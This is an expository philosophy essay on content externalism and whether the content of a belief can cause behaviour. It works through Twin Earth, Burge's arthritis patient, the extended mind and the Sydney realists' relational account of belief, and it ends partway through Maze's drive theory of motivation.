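# Externalism about cognition and whether the contents of beliefs can cause behaviour

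## Why it is puzzling that a belief's content should cause anything

Externalism about cognition is a family of views in philosophy and theoretical psychology which hold that what a person believes, or in some versions the believing itself, depends partly on things outside the person's body. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is inside. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs, and a belief seems to explain an action because of what it is about, such as the water in the glass or the time of the train. Yet a muscle contracts because of what happens in the nerve that reaches it. If whether a belief is about water depends on the believer's relation to something outside the body, it is hard to see how its being about water could help to move an arm.

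The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives a simple case. Lilian believes that the glass in front of her contains water, and this belief, together with her desires, leads her to reach for it. Suppose she is thirsty, picks up the glass and drinks.

We need to distinguish Lilian's belief, its content, her bodily movement and the outcome. The content of her belief is that there is water in the glass. Someone else could have a belief with the same content, and Lilian could hope that there is water in the glass instead of believing it. The movement is her arm extending and her fingers closing, and the outcome is that she swallows water. If someone has filled the glass with gin without her knowing, the belief, its content and the movement are the same, and only the outcome changes. If Lilian isn't thirsty, she still has the belief but doesn't reach for the glass.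 The puzzle is how the content of her belief could cause her arm to move.

Everyday explanations of behaviour rely heavily on the content of people's beliefs. If Lilian had believed that the glass held bleach, she would not have reached for it. The philosopher Fred Dretske contrasted such explanations with physiological ones in a case that Lockery and Stich retell. A man, also called Fred, walks to the kitchen for a drink. If he had believed that there was nothing to drink there, he would have stayed in the living room or searched elsewhere. But he walks because his muscles contract, and they contract in response to electrical impulses from his central nervous system. Dretske found it tempting to think that biology, not psychology, will ultimately explain what Fred does.

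Even if Fred's belief is an event in his brain, and so can move his legs, one can still ask which of the event's properties make his legs move. A cause usually has many properties that contribute nothing to a given effect. When a square paperweight falls into soft clay, its shape makes the dent square and its mass makes the dent deep, but its colour makes no difference. Dretske's example was a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness, and it would have broken just the same if she had been singing nonsense.

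If a belief's content were as internal to the brain as shape is to a paperweight, there would be no special reason to doubt that it could cause behaviour. But in the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave arguments that have persuaded many people that content is not internal in this way.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. It even has people who speak English and who may be perfect copies of people here. But the liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is not H2O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, living at that time, have the same feelings and inner monologue,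 and both use the word "water". Putnam argued that Oscar1's word applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, although nothing inside either man marks the difference.

Putnam argues that even in 1750 the word "water" did not cover both H2O and XYZ, because of how people explain such words. A speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that a thing counts as water if it is the same liquid as this, assuming that this is the same liquid as most of what people around here call "water". Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of research. An English speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that no one could yet detect. By 1850 chemists could detect it, but the meaning of the word had not changed. Putnam concluded that "meanings" just "ain't in the head".

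Strictly speaking, this argument is about words, and Putnam described the two Oscars as being in the same psychological state. Others extended the argument to belief. Colin McGinn did so in 1977, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002), and Burge argued in *Other Bodies* that identifying a person's mental states depends on the nature of the physical environment. When someone on Earth sincerely says "water quenches thirst", the belief they express is true if and only if H2O quenches thirst, whereas their twin's is true if and only if XYZ does. Since beliefs that are true under different conditions differ in content, the two beliefs have different contents.

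Lilian could have a twin with a glass of XYZ in front of her. Both women are thirsty, and both reach for their glasses and drink. Lilian believes that her glass contains water. Her twin, who has never encountered or heard of water, believes that her own glass contains something else, which philosophers call twin-water. The two are inner duplicates, meaning that they are the same in every internal respect and differ only in their surroundings. Content that can differ between inner duplicates is called wide content.

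A human body is about 60 per cent water, so no one from a planet without water could be a molecular copy of Lilian. This matters little to the argument, because Putnam also made it with elms and beeches, which he said he could not tell apart. On a planet where the two names are swapped, his double would mean beech by "elm". Neither man's body needs to contain wood, so the two could still be molecular copies.

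Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gave an example that doesn't involve other planets. A man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

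Burge then supposed that this man had lived in a different community from birth, with the same diseases and inner events, hearing and uttering the same sounds and making the same movements. In this community, doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. In Burge's view, this second patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him has a word that means arthritis and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is expressing a different belief, which is true, and the two patients' beliefs differ only because the people around them use the word differently.

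The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several critics of both arguments. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might count as a kind of water, depending on how one fills in Putnam's story, in which case there would be no difference in content to explain. Tim Crane objected to Burge that the patient has the same dispositions in both communities, so he has the same wider concept in both and merely uses the wrong word for it in the first. Crane's reading has some difficulty explaining why the patient gives up his view at the end of the first story instead of protesting that he had meant something wider all along. It also does little against Putnam's argument, because the Oscars make no mistakes about their own languages.

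Brian Loar concedes more, and his reply is perhaps the most troublesome. He accepted that different belief reports are true of the two patients, but denied that such reports capture the content that explains behaviour. Suppose that Jane knows both "arthritis" and the French "arthrite" but doesn't realise that they name the same disease. She applies the French word to her knee and the English one to her thigh. If a French doctor cures her "arthrite", she will go on looking for a cure for her thigh. Both beliefs make it true to say that she believes she has arthritis, but that report leaves out what we would need to know to predict what she does next.

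Putnam's and Burge's arguments support the claim that many contents are wide, and the content of a belief about the water in a glass is as good a candidate as any. They do not show that all contents are wide. If someone believes that something exists, it is difficult to imagine a duplicate of that person who doesn't believe this, however the people around the duplicate use words.

### The argument that wide content is idle

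Given wide content, the puzzle takes only a few lines to state.

1. Events inside Lilian's body produce her movements.
2. So inner duplicates who receive the same stimulation move in the same way.
3. Wide content can differ between inner duplicates.
4. So a difference in wide content makes no difference to how the body moves, and wide content seems to be causally idle.

The glass itself helps cause Lilian's movement, since she would not reach if light from it did not enter her eyes. But the glass affects her arm only through its effects inside her, and light from a glass of XYZ would have had the same effects. Most of the people in this debate accept that duplicates move alike. Burge built this claim into his case, and Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), treat it as the reason so many philosophers have complained that the external side of content does not explain anything.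 Behaviour seems to stay the same when the surroundings change but the inner structure does not.

The twins show that wide content can differ while movement stays the same, provided that they live on different planets or in different linguistic communities. It doesn't follow that content makes no difference to what Lilian does in her own environment. If she had not believed that there was water in front of her, she would not have put out her hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that remains true even if it is true only because, in her environment, what she believes varies with the state of her brain.

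Dretske's comparison with a vending machine gives the sceptic an answer. Gus puts a quarter into a machine and gets a drink. His coin is a quarter because it came from a United States mint, and a good counterfeit could match it in every intrinsic respect without being one. The machine reacts only to intrinsic features such as size and weight, and it is commercially viable because objects with those features are nearly always quarters. Gus's coin passes the same test as Lilian's belief, since he would very likely not have got a drink if he had not put in a quarter. Yet the coin's being a quarter had no effect inside the machine. Similarly, the content of Lilian's belief might reliably accompany a brain state that moves her arm without helping to move it. Statements about what she would have done otherwise would then be true even though the content caused nothing.

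The comparison with vending machines shows that a solution must do more than point out that content and behaviour go together, because a coin's value and the release of a drink also go together, though the value does not cause the release. The comparison does not prove that content has no effect on behaviour, since whether people work like vending machines is what is in dispute. Stephen Stich concluded that an explanatory psychology does not need content. Other philosophers have looked for narrow content, a kind that two people who are internally identical would have to share.

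This puzzle differs from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion problem. Kim argued that if every mental property has an underlying physical property in the brain, and that physical property is already enough to produce the behaviour, then the mental property plays no further part in causing it. His problem would arise even if content were wholly internal, whereas the puzzle about wide content arises because content depends on things outside the body.

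### Three views that share a name

"Externalism" covers at least three positions, and the argument about the twins affects them differently.

Putnam and Burge are content externalists. On their view, a belief can be an inner state even though its content depends on the individual's surroundings or history. Similarly, a mosquito bite is a mark on the skin, but it counts as a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy would not be one. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* corrects Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head, saying that they are, though external reality helps to settle which meanings they are. The puzzle about causation was posed for this view, on which an inner state could cause behaviour and the external contribution seems to add nothing.

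Clark and Chalmers defend the extended mind, the view that parts of the world outside the skin can be parts of a person's thinking. Some of their evidence comes from the computer game Tetris. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio worked out that players can turn a falling shape by 90 degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, whereas turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn the shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers count that turning as part of the thinking.

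Clark and Chalmers extend the claim to belief with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Because he always carries the notebook, can easily consult it and trusts what it contains, Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Twin Otto is the same from the skin inwards, but he once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, so he walks there instead. Here a difference outside the skin does change behaviour, and they conclude that content of this sort is not causally idle.

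"The Extended Mind" is right about Otto, but its answer doesn't carry over to Lilian. It extends the mind's boundary to include the notebook, so that the ink acts on Otto's legs as any local cause would. But another twin, in a faraway city, could have the same brain and the same ink in his notebook, with a different museum on his own 53rd Street. He and Otto would make the same movements even though their beliefs are about different buildings, so the puzzle about wide content recurs at the new boundary.

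The Sydney psychologists J. R. Maze and Joel Michell hold the most radical of the three positions, relational externalism. It descends from the philosopher John Anderson, and Mackay and Petocz (2011) set it out in *Essays in realism*. On this view, a belief is a relation between an organism and a situation, rather than an inner state with either inner or outer content. A situation is something's being the case, such as the cat's being on the mat or the water's being in the glass. Lilian's brain has to be in a suitable condition for her to stand in that relation, just as a person has to be somewhere to be north of Paris, but on this view nothing in her brain is the belief or stands for the water. Maze and Michell hold this because they think a thing's relations to other things cannot be part of what it is.

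For a content externalist, an inner belief can at least move the arm, even if its content seems to contribute nothing. On relational externalism, there is no such inner belief. The brain is only one of the two things the relation joins, and if its internal processes are enough to produce the movement, Lilian's relation to the water looks redundant. Mackay and Petocz report that Sharon Medlow, who belongs to the same tradition, observed that its realists had yet to explain clearly how a relation, taken as a whole, could be a cause.

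## Why Maze and Michell hold that a belief is a relation

The Sydney realists Maze and Michell gave up inner beliefs because they thought that the usual notion of a belief, as a state inside a person that is about something outside, makes no sense. Their reasons go back to an early twentieth-century dispute about knowledge. Idealist philosophers held that reality depends on minds, and some argued for this from the fact that nobody has ever found a thing of which no one was aware. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1929), in *Present Philosophical Tendencies*, first published in 1912, called this the argument from the "ego-centric predicament". He rejected it because anyone who looks for such a thing will be aware of whatever they find, whether or not things depend on minds.

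Perry was one of six philosophers who called themselves New Realists. In their joint book, *The New Realism* (1912), they maintained that the things people know do not depend on anyone's knowing them, and that the content of a person's knowledge is the thing itself, not a copy of it. John Anderson, a Scot who held the chair of philosophy at the University of Sydney from 1927 to 1958, built a philosophical system on their account of relations. Hibberd notes in *John Anderson's development of (situational) realism and its bearing on psychology today* that the system remains largely unknown outside Australia, but in Sydney it shaped the work of two psychologists. Maze drew on it in *The meaning of behaviour* (1983), where he set out to answer "Why did this person do that?" Michell worked out what the system implies about knowledge and belief in a 1988 review of Maze's work, *Maze's direct realism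 and the character of cognition*. Direct realism is the view that people know situations in the world themselves, with nothing in between.

### Relations and the things they join

Anderson supplied the thesis that a thing's relations are not part of what it is. Mackay and Petocz (2011), in *Realism and the state of theory in psychology*, illustrate it with a horse standing a metre behind a wall. That distance is not part of the horse or the wall. The horse can walk away and still be the same horse, and it could not stand behind the wall, or anywhere else, without a size and shape of its own.

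A constitutive relation is one that is supposed to be part of what a thing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Anderson* (2012), Anderson took the belief in such relations to be the central error of idealism. An idealist who says that to exist is to be perceived treats a thing's relation to a perceiver as the nature of the thing.

Anderson thought people made the same mistake about the perceiver. In 1929 he published an article arguing that consciousness does not exist. He accepted that people are conscious of things, but he held that being conscious of the rain is a relation between a person and the rain. He thought philosophers had turned this relation into a quality inside the person and then found that quality mysterious.

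Applied to belief, the argument goes like this.

1. A thing must have properties of its own before it can be related to anything.
2. So a thing's relations are no part of what it is.
3. Knowing relates a knower to a situation, and so does believing.
4. So neither the relation nor the situation is part of the knower.
5. So a belief can't be a state inside the knower that is what it is because of its object.
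6. Nor could such a state be a cause of behaviour, because nobody could say what it was apart from the thing it was about.

The argument is about situations rather than objects because Anderson thought that nobody can know an object on its own. The least one can know about a cat, for example, is something such as that it is on the mat. Likewise, Lilian knows that there is water in the glass, rather than simply knowing water. Most philosophers would take the words "there is water in the glass" to give the content of a state in her head. For Anderson and his followers, what she knows is the water's being in the glass, a situation that is on the table rather than in her head.

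The point about causes rests on the ordinary requirement that a cause and its effect can be described independently. We understand what happened when a batter sent a ball flying because we can describe the swing without mentioning where the ball went, and the ball's flight without mentioning the batter. If Lilian's belief consisted only in being about the water in the glass, we could not describe it without mentioning the water, and we would have no separate event to cite as the cause of her reaching.

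Maze had made a similar complaint in 1973 about attitudes, which social psychologists measure and then treat as causes of what people do. An attitude to a political party includes the thought that there is something good or bad in the party. Maze argued that whatever is good is good for someone, so the goodness is a relation between a person and the party. Psychologists had treated this relation as a mental state inside the person. Mackay and Petocz conclude that decades of debate about whether attitudes cause behaviour largely missed the point, because the concept of an attitude was incoherent.

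If knowing is a relation, something in the person must do the knowing, and it must have qualities of its own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Anderson (1893-1962)*, Anderson ruled out consciousness and will because both are relations, and concluded that emotions do the knowing and acting. He never worked out which emotions make up a mind or how they operate. Maze replaced emotions with drives, which are bodily mechanisms.

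### Describing a state by its object

The step from 1 to 2 is too quick. A thing may need some properties of its own and still depend on something else for part of what it is. A mosquito bite has its own size and colour, but it is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito caused it. Anderson could answer that there are two situations, the skin's being swollen and a mosquito's having caused the swelling, and that the word "bite" refers to both. That answer is reasonable and may well work for every example of this kind.

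But the same reasoning then applies to beliefs. A content externalist can say that Lilian's brain is in a certain state, which has electrical and chemical properties like any other brain state. We identify this state by mentioning the water because nobody knows enough about brains to pick it out in any other way. Similarly, a policeman may know a man only as the owner of the car outside. That description mentions a relation, but the man has his own height and weight and could still have broken the window.

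The argument does rule out an inner state with no nature apart from being about water. Mackay and Petocz accuse psychologists of believing in such a state. In their example, psychologists treat the belief that the cat is on the mat as a wholly internal state, independent of everything outside, yet specify it by its relation to the cat. This is a contradiction if specifying the state that way makes the cat part of what the state is, but not if psychologists mention the cat only to identify which state they mean.

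The requirement that causes be separately describable doesn't close this gap. An investigator who reports that a fire was started by whatever started it tells us nothing, but the faulty wire he is referring to still started the fire. So we can pick out a real cause with a useless description. Maze and Michell are entitled to insist that someone must eventually identify the cause independently of its effect. Psychologists who can identify a belief only by its object have not yet done so. Their work is unfinished, but that doesn't show that the notion is incoherent.

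This defence can free content externalists from the charge of incoherence, but they still have to say what content contributes. If the state moves Lilian's arm through its electrical and chemical properties, then the fact that it is about water seems to have nothing to do with the movement, which is the original puzzle.

Mackay and Petocz bring the same charge against functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief is its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They object that functionalists define mental processes by their relations and then treat them as independent things with measurable dimensions. But we define many ordinary things by what they do. An organ is a heart because it is for pumping blood, and it also weighs about 300 grams. Nobody thinks this makes hearts incoherent or unable to cause anything. Anderson would say that what does the pumping is a muscle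 with qualities of its own, and most functionalists would agree. They hold that in each person some brain state plays the role of a given belief, and they leave it to neuroscience to find out which.

The most doubtful assumption so far is that believing is a relation to a situation because knowing is. Lilian can know that there is water in the glass only if there is water in it. But she can believe it even if the glass holds gin, and then there is no such situation for her to be related to. Michell suggested that a person in error has failed to know something, rather than that they know some unreal situation. The verb "believes" takes an object, as "kicks" does, but this doesn't show that believing is a relation, since "looks for" also takes an object and people can look for unicorns, which don't exist.

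Even when a belief is true, the situation may not be enough to identify it. Loar's Jane could believe that she has arthritis in her knee under either the English or the French name for the disease, and she would act differently depending on which. If both beliefs relate her to a single situation, the state of her knee, relational externalists cannot explain the difference in her behaviour. They could reply that there are two situations, one of which involves what French doctors call "arthrite". Anderson's view leaves room for this, since he took the world to contain endlessly many situations, each endlessly complex. But we seem to count two situations here because of something about Jane rather than about her knee.

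Mackie, who was Anderson's pupil and took over his chair, had a more general worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Anderson used general principles to settle some questions that call for investigation, such as whether everything we speak of exists in the same way. Whether anything has a relation as part of its nature looks like another such question, and the horse and the wall, though good examples for Anderson, are easy ones.

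### How an inner symbol could mean anything

Even if it makes sense to describe a state of Lilian's brain as her belief about the water, it doesn't follow that this state stands for the water. Most cognitive psychologists think the state does stand for the water. They hold that people perceive, remember and reason by means of representations, which are inner items that guide behaviour by standing for things outside. Maze and Michell argue against this separately, without relying on Anderson's thesis about relations.

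Michell's argument, as Mackay and Petocz set it out, starts from how ordinary symbols work. The word "red" refers to red things because people use it for them. It can refer to red things for someone only if he knows the word, knows red things, and knows that people use the one for the other. A tourist who sees "vesi" on a tap in Helsinki learns nothing from it unless he already knows what water is and finds out that "vesi" is the Finnish word for it.

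Suppose Lilian knows about the water in her glass by having an inner symbol for it. If the symbol refers as words do, she must know the symbol, know that there is water in the glass, and know that the symbol stands for the water. But the symbol was supposed to explain how she comes to know that there is water in the glass, so the explanation is circular.

It doesn't help to say that some part of Lilian's brain understands the symbol for her, because that part would have to know both the symbol and the water, and we would need to ask how it came to know about the water. Philosophers call such an inner reader a homunculus, or little man. If he needs inner symbols of his own, he will need a smaller man inside him to read them. Mackay and Petocz report that when someone at a symposium pointed out to a distinguished experimental psychologist that his explanation relied on a homunculus, he replied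 that he didn't have a problem with that and continued his talk.

Michell does rely on Anderson's thesis to reject another reply, that inner symbols, unlike words, have their meaning built in, so nobody has to connect them with anything. He argues that reference is a relation between a symbol and something else, so it can't be inside the symbol, any more than the metre between the horse and the wall can be inside the horse. He thinks the inner states of computers support this, since they refer to things only because people interpret them.

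Terry McMullen, another writer in the Sydney tradition, attacked the usual account of where such meanings come from. Many psychologists suppose that a child begins with sensations that mean nothing to her, notices what some of them have in common, and so forms a concept. But to notice that two things are the same in some respect, she must already be able to recognise sameness, which is itself the kind of concept the account was meant to explain. McMullen concluded that concepts are "out there", in the way things are, and that children learn to recognise them. This still doesn't explain what happens in a child when she becomes able to recognise that two things are the same. A defender of the standard view could also say that a newborn's brain responds alike to similar things well before she notices that they are similar.

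### Whether the outer world drops out

Maze's other charge, made in *Representationism, Realism and the Redundancy of 'Mentalese'* (1991), is that representations would cut people off from the world. If a person knows only representations, he argued, she never knows the things they represent and has no grounds for thinking those things exist. She is left with solipsism, the view that nothing can be known to exist outside one's own mind. She also could not tell her true beliefs from her false ones, because she would have to compare her representations with the things they represent, which she never knows.

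Philosophers have raised this objection to theories of ideas for centuries. Fodor, whose *The Language of Thought* (1975) did much to establish the modern theory of representation, thought that cognitive science had escaped it. On his account, light from a glass reaches Lilian's eyes and starts a chain of physical events that ends in a representation that guides her hand. Since the chain begins with the glass, nobody could conclude that there might be no glass.

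Maze answered that Fodor was not entitled to mention the glass. If all knowledge is of representations, that includes the scientist's knowledge as well as Lilian's. When he talks about the glass, the light and her eyes, he is talking about his own representations. He can describe the causal chain only by assuming that he has direct knowledge, which nobody has if his theory is true.

This argument works against anyone who says that the things we know are representations, but a theorist may say only that we know things by means of representations. When Lilian looks at the glass, a small upside-down image of it forms on each of her retinas, and without these images she would not see it. She doesn't see the images, though, and nobody infers from their existence that people only ever see their own retinas. In the same way, a representation in her brain could help her come to know about the glass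 without being a thing she knows about. The scientist who studies her likewise knows about the glass and the light by having representations of them.

Mackay and Petocz would probably say that writers like Fodor do treat all knowledge as indirect, and plenty of careless language in psychology supports them. Textbooks often describe the mind as looking at mental images or consulting its model of the world. But Fodor could drop that way of talking and keep nearly all of his theory, because the processes he describes depend on what the representations do in the brain, not on whether anyone is aware of them.

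The complaint about telling true from false is weaker still. Mackay and Petocz say that direct knowledge need not be certain, and that any claim to know something may turn out to be wrong. So if someone has secretly filled Lilian's glass with gin, she is no better able to notice under direct realism than under representationalism. On either theory, people check their beliefs by finding out more, and Lilian would have to sniff the drink, taste it or ask.

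### Maze and the language of thought

Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, which he called mentalese. He argued that a child learning the word "robin" has to work out what it applies to, and she can do so only if she can already think something like "this word applies to birds of that kind". She therefore needs a way of representing robins before she has a word for them. The same is true of every other word in her first language, so Fodor concluded that she must have been born with another language.

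Many psychologists who would not go as far as Fodor agree that perception requires prior information. They think that to come to believe there is a robin on the lawn, a person has to match what reaches the eyes against something already in the mind, such as a template or a schema. Fodor's innate language supplies the part of this information that nobody could have learned, because any learning would depend on it.

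Maze asked where the stock came from. If it is innate, it must have evolved in ancestors who dealt with the world. But according to Fodor, those ancestors had no direct knowledge of the world either, so they would have needed a stock of their own to perceive anything. Maze thought that Fodor had moved the problem of how knowledge begins from the infant to the species without solving it.

This can be answered, because evolution can fit an animal to its surroundings without any of its ancestors having known about them. Polar bears are white because white bears caught more seals, and no bear had to know the colour of snow. An inner state that picks out small birds could have spread similarly, because animals that had it ate better. But this doesn't show that such a state would be a symbol with a meaning, as mentalese requires. Maze was right that selection for useful responses doesn't obviously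 give an animal a language.

Maze thought that nobody needs an inner language, because situations already have the structure that Fodor wanted mentalese to provide. For example, the robin's being on the lawn is a fact about the bird and the lawn. Maze also thought reasoning was a kind of perceiving. When someone works out that the shop must be closed because it is Sunday and the shop closes on Sundays, she sees that one situation has to hold if two others do. Her thinking may fit a rule of logic, but she hasn't applied the rule to sentences in her head.

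This has some appeal as a description of following a simple argument, but it is incomplete as psychology because it doesn't explain why people see some consequences at once and miss others that follow just as surely. Someone who believes in mentalese can at least try to explain this, for instance by saying that long chains of steps overload memory. Mackay and Petocz admit that Maze had no comparable explanation. They say he could not have had one, because nearly all the research had gone into the rival theory, and that he was only setting out conditions that any account of knowledge must meet.

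He was right about that. In 2008 Fodor was still writing that there was no serious alternative to the representational theory. He also opposed direct realists outside Sydney. The American psychologist J. J. Gibson had argued that people perceive their surroundings directly, and Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) replied to him in a 58-page paper, *How direct is visual perception?* They began by remarking that what a scientific Establishment believes is "always more or less untrue", but they defended the Establishment's view of perception.

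### Representations without a reader

Michell's charge of circularity assumes that a symbol stands for something only if somebody takes it to. Some philosophers deny that inner representations are symbols of that kind. The number of rings in a tree's trunk depends on the tree's age, so the rings carry information about its age, and they did so long before anyone counted them. Dretske built a theory of knowledge and belief on information in this sense.

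Information alone doesn't guide anything, since a tree makes no use of the information in its rings. An old-fashioned thermostat does use the information it carries. Inside it, a strip made of two metals bends as the air cools, until it touches a contact and turns the heating on. The makers put the strip there because its bend depends on the temperature. No part of the thermostat has to know the strip, the temperature and the connection between them. Ruth Millikan and others have proposed that natural selection can do what the thermostat's makers did. On their view, an inner state represents whatever it had to correspond to for the resulting behaviour to help the animal's ancestors.

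Michell would not have called this reference. He held that one thing refers to another only if a third party takes it to, so we can use the strip to tell the temperature, but it means nothing to the thermostat. He was right that the strip doesn't refer as words do. But a theorist of information can accept this and still have the inner state she needs, one that depends on something outside and steers behaviour because of that dependence.

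The charge of circularity works against any theory that requires a person, or some part of a person, to understand the inner symbol. It refutes the traditional picture of a mind inspecting its own ideas, and it counts against every psychological theory in which a system "interprets" what it has stored and nobody explains how. It fails against theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, though they may have other faults. The charge of solipsism applies even more narrowly, only to people who hold that representations are the things we know.

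Michell's objection applies less clearly to Fodor. In his theory, the brain processes the symbols of mentalese by their shape, as a computer does, so they need no reader. But shape doesn't settle what a symbol means, and if Fodor had held that the meaning is built in, Michell's objection would stand. In later work, Fodor tried to explain meaning by the causal connections between symbols and things in the world. That explanation doesn't require anyone who already knows about the water, so it isn't circular.

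The remaining disagreement is smaller than either side makes it sound. Mackay and Petocz accept that people can know things only because their brains are in suitable states. They think realist neuroscientists should look for those states and find out what makes a brain sensitive to situations, which they admit is a "very big" task. A follower of Dretske would look for much the same states but call them representations. She can reply that her description explains why the brain has states that depend on the water in the first place. Realists could answer that "this state depends on the water, and animals with such states survived" explains just as much without mentioning representation.

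### Seeing what someone else believes

Michell concluded that, because belief is a relation, we can sometimes see what other people believe. On the usual view, each person can observe only their own beliefs and has to infer other people's from what they say and do. Many psychologists therefore think that children acquire a "theory of mind", a set of hypotheses about other people's hidden beliefs and desires. Mackay and Petocz point out that Michell's position conflicts with this account.

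To observe a relation, one must observe both things it relates. Someone who could see only the horse could not see that it was behind the wall. Similarly, someone who examined only Lilian's brain would never find her belief, however good the instruments, because her brain is only one of the two things the belief relates. But a friend across the table can see both Lilian and the water in her glass. Michell, developing a suggestion of Maze's, held that the friend can often see the belief as well, in how Lilian's movements fit her surroundings. Her hand opens to about the width of the glass as it approaches. If the friend slides the glass along the table, her hand follows it, and if he puts a saucer over the glass, she lifts it off before drinking.

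A person can see two things without seeing how they are related. For example, one can look at two cousins without seeing that they are cousins. If believing is more like being a cousin than like being behind a wall, which one can see, Lilian's friend will still have to infer what she believes. The fit between Lilian's movements and the glass is supposed to let her friend see the belief, but some things fit their surroundings without believing anything. Pupils narrow in bright light, and young sunflowers turn with the sun.

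Michell's best answer would be that many different movements fit the belief that there is water in the glass. A sunflower can only turn towards the sun, whereas Lilian reaches, lifts the saucer, and gets up and walks round the table if the glass is too far away. An internalist will say that her friend is inferring her belief from evidence, as the usual view holds. But an onlooker also has to watch a man take several steps to see that he is limping, and nobody supposes that the limp is hidden behind the steps. If Michell is right, Lilian's belief can be seen in her movements in the same way, at least while she is acting on it. A man who lies awake in the dark remembering that his train leaves at seven does nothing that would show an onlooker his belief.

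## How drives and knowledge together guide movement

Maze thought that no belief moves anyone by itself. The man lying awake knows that his train leaves at seven, but he will get up in time if he wants to catch it and stay in bed if he has decided not to go. Two cats may both see fish in a bowl, but if one has just eaten its fill, only the other goes to the bowl. The Sydney psychologist Simon Boag (2014), in *Ego, drives, and the dynamics of internal objects*, calls ideas "policy-neutral", meaning that having an idea doesn't settle what anyone will do about it.

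The cats show that knowing about food isn't enough to make an animal eat. Hunger isn't enough either, since a hungry cat that hasn't noticed the fish won't go to the bowl, so the example doesn't show that hunger matters more than knowledge. Maze thought that drives come first, and newborn babies are better evidence for this. A hungry baby sucks before it has learned anything about milk, whereas a full baby usually turns away from the breast even when it knows the milk is there.

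Some philosophers think moral beliefs are an exception. A man may visit his aunt in hospital because he believes he ought to, although he doesn't want to. Maze would have looked for a motive behind the belief, such as a fear of disapproval that goes back to parents who rewarded good behaviour with affection. He may often have been right, but someone has to find the motive in each case rather than assume it is there.

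### Explaining an action by its goal

Psychologists often supply the motive by saying what the person was trying to achieve. William McDougall, who made purpose the basis of his whole psychology, defended this practice. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* he proposed to start from deliberate human actions, which we understand best, and work down to simpler and more obscure kinds of behaviour.

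Maze thought this was the wrong way round. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned red looks for something in the paper and something that acted on it. A psychologist who asks why a student works so hard may answer that the student has a "need for achievement". If he can say only that this need makes people strive to achieve things, he has said that the student strives because of whatever makes her strive. *The meaning of behaviour* treats "Because he chose" and "Because he wanted to" as answers of the same kind, which sound final but don't explain what happened in the person.

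This is a version of the logical connection argument. It holds desires to the same requirement that Maze and Michell applied to beliefs. We can't say what a desire to drink is without mentioning drinking, so the desire can't cause the drinking. In the 1950s and early 1960s, several philosophers used this argument to claim that reasons are not causes. But Maze thought that actions have causes, so he concluded that psychologists needed a different way of describing them.

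The American philosopher Donald Davidson answered the argument in 1963, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He argued that a useless description can still pick out a real cause, as the faulty wire illustrated. A desire that we can describe only as a desire to drink may also be a state of the brain that a physiologist could describe without mentioning drinking. Davidson's view prevailed, and according to Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, the orthodox theory is now that an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's reasons cause in the right way. Löhrer rejects this theory but, unlike Maze, he keeps the purposes and explains actions by the values they realise.

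Davidson's reply shows that the argument doesn't prove that desires can't be causes. Explanations by desire are also less empty than Maze claimed. If Lilian reaches for the glass because she wants a drink, she isn't reaching for it to water a plant, and she would probably accept a carton of juice instead. Wanting a drink also doesn't logically guarantee that she will reach for the glass, since she may be too polite to help herself.

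Maze's demand that psychologists eventually find out what the desire is in itself still stands. He also complained that philosophers like Davidson agreed that reasons cause actions but were reluctant to admit that something causes the reasons, and went on writing as if a person generates her own behaviour in pursuit of her goals. Maze wanted to treat desire as "being driven by" something instead of "striving towards" something else. Some psychologists still make a similar complaint. Early researchers used motivation to explain eating and mating, and *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* objects that later researchers have stretched it to cover far more complicated behaviour without opening the "black box".

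### The drive cycle

Maze took the outline of his alternative from Freud, who held that a few inborn bodily mechanisms, or drives, lie behind everything people do. Freud had described these mechanisms as if they were plumbing, and neurologists objected that the central nervous system contains no plumbing. Maze dropped the comparison and called drives "biological engines". He thought they were much more complicated than the motors inside Disneyland's mechanical monsters, but no more mysterious in principle.

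As Mackay and Petocz describe it, a drive works like this.

1. Certain stimuli excite a centre in the brain. The animal is born with a centre that responds to these stimuli and not to others.
2. The excited centre sets off certain simple actions, such as sucking and swallowing, which are also inborn.
3. If the actions have the right effects on the body, feedback from those effects switches the centre off and the actions stop. In a feeding baby, for example, the feedback might be a change in blood sugar.
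4. Over many such cycles, the animal learns which variations on the actions, and which objects, end the excitation, and in what circumstances.

The drive sets off an action that ends the excitation in the surroundings where babies have usually found themselves, but no part of this cycle is directed at a goal. A hungry baby will suck a finger as readily as a nipple, and because the finger doesn't change its blood sugar, the baby stays hungry.

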